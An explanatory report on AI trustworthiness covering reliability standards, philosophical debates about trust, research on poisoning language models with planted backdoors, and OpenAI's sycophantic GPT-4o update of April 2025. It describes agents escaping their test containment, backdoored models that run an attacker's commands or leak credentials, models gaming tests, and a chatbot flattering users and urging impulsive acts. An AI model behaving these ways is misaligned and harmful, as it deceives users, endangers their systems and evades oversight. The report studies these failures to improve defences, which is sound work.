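# Trustworthiness of AI systems beyond their outputs: reliability, robustness and the conditions of development and deployment

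## What is being trusted: the model, the deployed system and the organisation behind it

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its ability to meet the expectations of the people it affects, in a way that someone can check. The subject draws on reliability engineering (the study of how, and how often, machines fail), technical standards, law and the philosophy of trust. Most public comparisons of AI systems measure only how often a model, the trained program that turns an input into an output, answers test questions correctly. But people usually use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the data, software, tools, permissions, machines and people through which the model does its work. Any of these other parts can change or fail while the model stays the same.

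*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an invented example of a maintenance assistant that looks up repair procedures for technicians. The assistant retrieves an old version of a procedure that has since been updated. Its language model presents the old version as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. Each part seems fine on its own: the search found a document on the right topic, the model reported what the document contained, and the technician followed the instructions. A test of the language model would have found no fault.

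### Reliability under given conditions

The standard definitions come from ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiable means that somebody can measure this ability or demonstrate it with objective evidence. The vocabulary lists fifteen characteristics that may matter, depending on the product and the sector, and applies the term to organisations as well as to products and data.

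Reliability, one of the fifteen, is the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time and "under given conditions". According to the notes to the definition, time can mean calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, and whoever makes the claim should always state the unit. Conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the same wording in its AI risk framework, which it is now revising. In that framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics.

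Made-up figures for the maintenance assistant show how much the conditions matter. Suppose it searches a copy of the procedure library that refreshes every Sunday night. One factory revises 1 in every 1,000 procedures each week, and another revises 50 in every 1,000. If the revisions fall evenly through the week, an average of half a week's revisions are missing from the copy at any moment, so a lookup returns an outdated procedure 0.05% of the time at the first factory and 2.5% of the time at the second. At 200 lookups a week, that is one outdated procedure every ten weeks at the first factory and five every week at the second. The model, software and refresh schedule are identical at both, so any estimate of the assistant's reliability has to specify the factory.

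ISO/IEC define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". They adapted the phrase from an earlier AI standard that used "any" circumstances, which no real system could satisfy, but the new wording requires somebody to specify which circumstances count. A workable reading is that a robust system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs, tools or surroundings depart from normal. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting the system should also act in ways that keep potential harm to people small. For example, an assistant that finds an undated procedure and refers the technician to a supervisor is behaving robustly, even though it hasn't completed its task.

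Validation means showing with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a "specific intended use or application", a definition NIST takes from ISO's quality-management standard. Because the intended use is specific, an engineer can validate the assistant for the first factory and still have shown very little about whether it suits the second.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

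The claim "the assistant is 99% reliable" is therefore too incomplete to be true or false. Pan and colleagues ask that any such figure come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The failure definition is the written rule for which outcomes and actions count as failures. It should cover actions because many newer systems are agents, which carry out a task through a series of steps such as calling tools or changing files. An agent that finishes its task by opening records it had no permission to read has failed, even if the result is perfect. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human. (Whether assessors should judge the process at all, or only outcomes, is disputed, and this report returns to the question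 when it discusses outside assessors of AI companies.) The rule about reasoning is hard to apply because, as they concede, a model can write a fluent chain of reasoning after it has reached its answer, so checking the written steps does not establish how it got there.

The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim holds, including the drift and the attacks that the operator expects. For the assistant, it might cover trained technicians, two product lines and a library no more than a day old. An ordinary accuracy test would leave out only the limit on the library's age.

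Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It needs a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls, because ten reported incidents in a hundred uses indicate a much higher failure rate than ten in a million. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while the conditions remain "materially unchanged", and that any change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow calls for a record and a fresh test of whatever it affects. A change in the setting can also invalidate evidence. If the second factory doubles its rate of revisions, last year's test no longer shows how the assistant performs there, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

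What counts as material is left open, though it matters a good deal. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) approaches the problem from the user's side. A clinician who works with a diagnostic system learns over time when its warnings deserve attention. An update can make that knowledge wrong without anyone noticing. The same input now gives a different output, and the clinician cannot tell why. Reliance that was justified last month may therefore no longer be justified, even if the new version is better on average. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, while freezing the system would let its performance decline as conditions change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting a threshold in advance, above which the people affected by a change must be told about it. They illustrate this with a medical example but have not tried it in a hospital. Pan and colleagues' programme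 is similarly limited. Its case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of perception errors, and extending it to tool-using agents will require better logs.

### Where failures start

The same engineers sort failures into four levels. At the lowest level, a technical component (the model, its data, the search layer or the servers) produces something wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to the case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

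The operating loop, the cycle in which an agent takes in information, plans and acts, sits above it. The loop can fail while each output looks plausible, for instance when an agent repeats a failed step without limit because it has no stopping rule. Failures of agent conduct are breaches of authority, honesty, privacy or oversight, such as deleting files outside the folder the agent has permission to change. These failures can occur even when the agent's stopping rules work as designed.

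The highest level is network and governance, which covers problems in how several agents, or the people in charge of them, work together. Suppose three agents check the same document and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one error in a thousand. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure may be much closer to one in ten.

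One kind of incident involves all four. In several recent tests of hacking ability, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. In Pan and colleagues' breakdown of such a case, the agent finds an open network path (component), continues past the intended boundary (loop), affects real systems without authorisation (conduct), and thereby exposes weak oversight of the test itself (governance).

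The maintenance assistant's failure is harder to assign to one level. The search layer returned a superseded document, which looks like a component failure. No step checked the document's date, which suggests a failure in the loop. Perhaps nobody was responsible for withdrawing old procedures, in which case the root cause is governance. The levels are more useful as a list of places to look than as categories for incidents, and an investigator who stops at the first level that fits will probably fix the wrong thing.

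### The quarrel over the word

Engineers use "trustworthy" in its plainest sense. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and on this view a trustworthy AI system is a dependable one. People who disagree about much else can still agree on a test for this. The definition is also broader than critics tend to assume, because service failures include cases where a system met its specification but the specification described the job badly. A company could not excuse the maintenance assistant on the grounds that its specification did not mention outdated procedures.

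The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI go further, listing seven requirements. Accuracy and reliability both fall under one of them, technical robustness and safety, while transparency, accountability and fairness come under separate requirements. The EU's AI Act has since made much of this binding for high-risk systems, including a duty of robustness, which has its own section below. The best argument for the longer list is that good average performance can hide unfair treatment of some people. A credit-scoring model might be right for 95% of applicants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the pool, but for only 60% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 91.5%, enough to meet a 90% requirement, yet the remaining tenth of applicants would have little reason to trust it.

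A defender of the engineering view could reply that the specification should have set a minimum for each group, which would make fairness another requirement the system must meet dependably. Ferrario and Hatherley read the European approach in much this way. On their reading, a system is trustworthy in a given use if it functions correctly there, measured against explicit requirements derived from the principles. This works for error rates but less well for accountability, which concerns who answers for the system and cannot be a property of the software.

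Mitja Kara, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, argues that the European and American frameworks struggle to put the longer list's broad ideals into practice. Kara also repeats the philosopher Reinhardt's complaint that "trustworthiness" has become a "conceptual sponge". If the word covers every good quality, it becomes hard to say what would count as untrustworthy. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the missing definition to different worldviews rather than a technical gap. Some people take trustworthiness to be a question of measurement, while others take it to be one of relationships, power or everyday checking. This explanation is plausible, but a discussion at a single university is weak support for it.

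A different approach is to ask what exactly someone is trusting the system to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that all human trust in AI is trust that some contract will hold, and that the contract must be explicit. A contract here is any commitment about behaviour in a given context, whether or not it is legally binding. Their best argument starts from a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right on one recognisable type of case and usually wrong on another, a user can rely on it for the first type, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. A single accuracy figure would not let the user tell the two types apart.

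*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) collects such contracts into a profile for each system. One contract might require accuracy above 90%. Another might require the service to be up 99.9% of the time over any 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime, with no single outage longer than ten minutes. A score tracks how well the system meets its contracts over time. It typically declines as the world changes and jumps when the designers retrain the model. In the paper's toy example, the score depends only on accuracy. It is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when accuracy is below 90% but at least 70%, and 0 when accuracy is below 70%.

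The score is tidy, but it depends heavily on where someone sets the thresholds. A fall from 99% to 90% accuracy means ten times as many errors, yet the score stays the same. Contracts can also be too narrow. *Trust in AI* (2022) treats trustworthiness as the estimated likelihood that a model will succeed on a given contract, and acknowledges that a model may be very trustworthy on one precise, narrow contract and not on others. The maintenance assistant could have kept a contract to report documents faithfully and still have misled the technician, so someone has to identify the right contract first.

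Some people think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI systems at all. People rely on a ladder and may be hurt if it breaks, but the ladder has not betrayed them. Philosophers widely accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase that *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes from the literature. Many think the extra factor is goodwill or a sense of obligation. If present AI systems have neither, calling them trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category error. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, objected in 2019 that only humans can be either. Talk of trusting a machine can also draw attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it.

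The distinction also affects safety arguments. According to *Honesty and Its Limits*, honesty makes sense only between parties who can have reasons for trust or distrust. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose safety rests on its not being an agent. On the paper's account, such a system could be neither honest nor dishonest, so an argument for its safety cannot rely on both its lack of agency and its honesty. Anthropic treats its model Claude as an appropriate object of trust, which leaves room for honesty but gives up the argument from lack of agency. The philosophers Simion and Kelp, who do not share the paper's premise, tie trustworthiness to obligations that come from a thing's function, which would allow a machine to be trustworthy without goodwill.

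*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, takes the middle position that the technology should be reliable and the other agents involved should be trustworthy. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network of relations in which humans still play a fundamental role, not to the artefact alone. This seems right for the maintenance case. The technician relies on the assistant but trusts, in the fuller sense, the company, which is supposed to withdraw old procedures and answer for any failure to do so.

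Every side needs the system to work. Engineers mean little else by trustworthiness, the European list includes it, contracts are promises about it, and even the sceptics want machines that people can safely rely on. The discussion below therefore concentrates on reliability and robustness, and covers fairness, privacy and transparency only where a failure of reliability raises them.

### What practitioners mean

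People who build such systems mostly agree with the engineers. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and government. The interviewees gave similar answers: a trustworthy system has to do its job, do it consistently, and do nothing beyond it. On the last point, one interviewee from defence surveillance worried that a system could do its job perfectly well while "talking to some secret server somewhere". Another, who works on crew planning for airlines, described output that is right eight times out of ten, with the added problem that nobody could tell which two were wrong.

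They disagreed about how to achieve this. Some measure results in use and make corrections. Others rely on staged testing and risk analysis. One of them, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, has a target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, or one in roughly 11,000 years of continuous running, but said the field lacks the tools to show that anyone has met it. A third group accepts some variation and watches for drift. A fourth assumes the model is untrustworthy and puts safeguards around it. In one national government's digital service, where about 94% of development staff use generative AI daily, the rules forbid giving the model real personal data.

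Fairness and bias were not among the interviewees' primary concerns, which Bosch and colleagues consider a finding in itself. The result may reflect whom they interviewed. They chose interviewees for variety and did not seek a representative sample. Most were software architects and technical leads, few worked in legal or compliance departments, and the sample leaned towards large organisations in Europe and North America. The questions also centred on software engineering with generative AI, where unfair decisions about loans or patients are less likely to come up. The researchers used language models to help summarise the interviews, but they checked the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts.

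## Training data: how a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a hidden fault

Practitioners want a system to do only its job, but this is hard to test. A language model can pass every test its developers set and still carry a behaviour that an outsider planted through the training data. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data. Data poisoning means planting text to corrupt the models that train on it. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

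In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of a model's pretraining data to poison it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker did, and one study put the share at 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

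### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model. They ran each of the resulting 24 configurations three times, for 72 models in all.

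The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. This does little harm, and researchers can measure it right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is detectable only once the model has learned to refuse them.

To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations, using the set without the trigger as the control. Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. When perplexity with the trigger was more than 50 above the control, the text had visibly broken down.

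With 250 poisoned documents, the gap exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The team tried only three amounts, so the "near-constant" number needed could still vary somewhat. If anything, the larger models needed fewer poisoned documents. Charts published by Anthropic show the gibberish starting after the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had trained on roughly 100 to 125 of them, and somewhat later in the smallest model.

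### Count and share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required the same poisoned share of training data as for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to hold the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
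| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

For the largest model, the older assumption of 0.1% would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

The same pattern appeared in a second set of experiments, where the planted behaviour was switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples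 or 100,000. In curves fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows, though the team warns that other formulas would fit about as well.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could partly explain why clean data dilutes the poison so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of data for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so little in it contradicts the planted rule. Still, the backdoor slowly weakened when the team continued training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text alone.

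### Why tests of the output miss it

An ordinary test counts a model's failures on a sample of inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, a poisoned model scores about the same as a clean one. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model stayed within one percentage point of the original.

Running more random tests doesn't help. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible phrases. A tester who tried a million a day would need about 170,000 years on average to find the right one, while the attacker already knows it and can use it on the first day. A failure rate from random testing reliably predicts failures in use only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs, and the attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't.

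Auditors who suspect a hidden behaviour but can only ask the model questions do only a little better. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour one politician in certain conversations. Their audits found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about.

### Harmful behaviour and later training

The October 2025 study did not settle whether 250 documents in the pretraining data could plant a fault worse than gibberish output. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the AI Security Institute's short public statement on the work, mentions that backdoors can cause leaks of sensitive data, but the pretraining experiments did not plant a backdoor of that kind or cover models above 13 billion parameters.

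Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In small trials, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger set almost eliminated it in Pythia. But this training targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, and a real developer would not know what to target.

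Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The poisoning trained the models to run an attacker's command on the user's machine. This behaviour survived all the later training, and more strongly in larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text, the models produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Capability tests did not reveal the fault. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

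Those results came from poisoning 0.1% of the data, or roughly half a million documents, so they don't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The study also can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow, because all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

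Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with size. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor that needed no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the rate at which the model preferred the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning cut that increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest, with 65 million, fine-tuning cut an increase of 18.6 points only to 7.4. The two studies may not conflict, because ordinary fine-tuning can affect a general preference in any conversation but has little chance to correct a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and both studies used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

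### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Training a small trial model on each batch of data and looking for odd behaviour can fail to catch poison, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same user name. The resulting model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 clean lists, requested under other names or none. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German at most 4% of the time.

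Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with German. It mostly settles on the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model of this, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

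$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour on the task and on the name. With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%, and 100,000 closely matching clean ones raise that to 76%. The team picked these values to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness to 72% is not a confirmation. The formula also fails to explain why, in a second model, a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

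The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used training examples of a model gaming its tests, under an instruction that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of answers under that instruction were misaligned, close to the 4.3% without this training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the rate was 15.7%. All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning on two small models, so it is unknown whether the same happens in pretraining.

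Fine-tuning studies differ on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) again found that the number mattered, for a backdoor that makes an agent leak login credentials. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the share decided success in another kind of attack, where 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as twice as many of each. Model size may matter too. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones more susceptible. The number of poisoned examples seems a good guide for simple triggered backdoors, but developers should not treat 250 as a safety limit.

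### Requirements on development

"The model contains no backdoor" is a poor requirement because nobody can currently verify it. A developer can, however, show where its data came from and who was able to change the data or the model. The EU's AI Act gives some developers a legal reason to do so, since it lists data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems must guard against.

A record of data sources would list, for each document, where and when the developer obtained it, which filters it passed and which training runs used it. An assessor can test the record by drawing fifty documents from the training set and asking for their history. Such records matter because a developer can't count on later training to remove poison, as Hu and colleagues' agents show. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, argues for them because nobody can filter poison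 out later, but that is too strong, since much of the planted preference faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

The evidence that records prevent poisoning is indirect. Graf and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of web pages carry public comments, that 72% of comments survive the conversion of pages to plain text, and that 5.5% of the remainder passes the quality filters. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into a training set takes far more than 250 attempts. The filters they studied work on whole pages and do not separate the site owner's text from a stranger's. They therefore suggest that giving less weight to pages where anyone can post might help, but they did not test this. Records are more clearly useful after poisoning is discovered, when the developer needs to know which models were trained on the bad source.

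Inspecting the data works better on small datasets. In Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mixture, about 3% of the examples were poisoned, so a random sample of 100 had a 96% chance of including at least one. If the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set were all about as long as the poisoned ones, only one in 620,000 was poisoned, and a sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including one. Pretraining data therefore needs automatic screening of every document. Even a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents mainly forces the attacker to plant more, since 250 out of 25,000 would still get through.

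Integrity checks detect changes made to data after collection. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers bought lapsed web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. Checking downloads against hashes recorded when the dataset was compiled would expose any content swapped in at those addresses, but it would not detect a document that was already poisoned when its hash was recorded.

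Controlled access matters most in fine-tuning, where fewer than a hundred examples can be enough to plant a fault. Souly and colleagues note that this data often comes from outside contractors, and researchers at Anthropic include a malicious insider among the threats to a fine-tuned safety filter. A reasonable rule is that a second person must approve any added data or new training run, and that a log records each change. Given Clarke and colleagues' results, the rule should also require testing the final mixture, and testing it again whenever the clean part changes.

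A signed model file carries a code that only the developer's private key could have produced, so a customer can check that the file is the one the developer released. This guards against a copy that someone has secretly retrained, such as the agent in *SilentCall*, which leaks credentials without changing its visible answers. But a developer that has unknowingly trained a backdoored model will sign it like any other. The case for hashes, access rules and signatures rests on how they work and on experience with other software. The poisoning experiments described here did not measure how many attacks these safeguards would stop.

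Some tools examine the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is promising, but with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%, and the scanner did less well when the planted behaviour varied. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent may do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. They did not test this either, but it doesn't depend on finding the trigger.

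## Updates: the ChatGPT change of April 2025 that passed its tests

Even without an attacker, a developer can introduce a fault while trying to improve a model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with a new version of the same name, and it completed the rollout the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some of them soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential".

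By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives these details. The software developer Willison (2025), in a piece of the same title, likened OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

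### How the flattery got in

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI found that, after the April update, the model complimented users excessively and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This matters because many people ask chatbots for personal advice.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had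 looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that each pass tests on their own can fail when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training scores a candid answer 0.25 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each cut that lead by 0.1. The candid answer still leads by 0.15 with any one change and by 0.05 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training begins to favour it.

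It is uncertain how far this describes GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and its account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a simpler finding from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who partly blamed the system prompt used at launch.

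### What each test showed

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines the ones it wants into a single model, and evaluates that model before release. It therefore tested the April changes together, but none of its tests covered the behaviour that went wrong.

In offline evaluations, staff run a model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April results were generally good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

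Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, but some reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

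OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. These focused on harm by malicious users, with some checks of answers about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress. A model could pass all these tests and still encourage an ordinary user to act on impulse.

The last step was an A/B test. OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one. Users preferred the new version and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

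Managers then had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and they launched the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the things the A/B test counted, so the test was far from independent confirmation, though it must have looked like it. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing. The testers' judgement didn't share that bias, which was a reason to give it more weight than such a vague concern would usually get. Still, OpenAI has not said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight would have seemed sensible beforehand.

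### A release rule that could have stopped it

The Model Spec described the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but a release rule must also define failure and state what happens when a model fails. To test for sycophancy, testers could describe the same business plan twice, once as an enthusiastic owner and once as a sceptical investor, and count a failure whenever the model's verdict shifts to match the speaker's attitude. The rule might block any version that fails on 2% more of these pairs than an agreed reference version. It should also cover unforeseen problems. For instance, if two testers independently report the same unease, the launch could wait until someone has written a test for it.

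The rule has to apply to the combined model. Testing every possible combination is impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. The developer can instead test the full set and, if it fails, train ten more versions that each leave out one change. In the invented example above, leaving out any of the three changes would put the candid answer ahead again. If even this is too expensive for a large model, the developer can at least put fewer changes into each update.

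A rollback rule should name a version that has passed the relevant test, which may not be the most recent one. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Their newspaper, *The New York Times*, uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. Nobody can attribute these cases as a group to an update that lasted a few days, and the reporting does not establish how much the chatbot contributed to each. But some of the problem remained after OpenAI restored the March version.

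### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI made these commitments:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on testers' judgement alone and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, broaden its other evaluations and check more closely whether models followed the Model Spec.
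- It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through concerns testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-4o's successor, lists offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the same grader also scored the offline test, the model may have improved partly by learning to satisfy that grader. The A/B results are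 more persuasive because they come from real conversations. They also fit what experts told Fortune (2025) soon after the incident, that targeted fixes might bring small improvements but a full solution would need more substantial changes to training.

Later reports cover more, but outsiders can't use them to track that score. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI estimated its rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), on the default model released that May, covers emotional reliance and mental health in long simulated conversations but has no sycophancy score.

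It is harder to tell whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on tests involving gore and sexual content, and OpenAI released it with an extra safeguard against sexual content and stricter limits on both for users it believed to be minors. That may have been reasonable, but the report does not give the score that would have stopped the release. OpenAI would also have little reason to announce an update that it held back. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and users' daily return was one of the measures that had favoured the April version.

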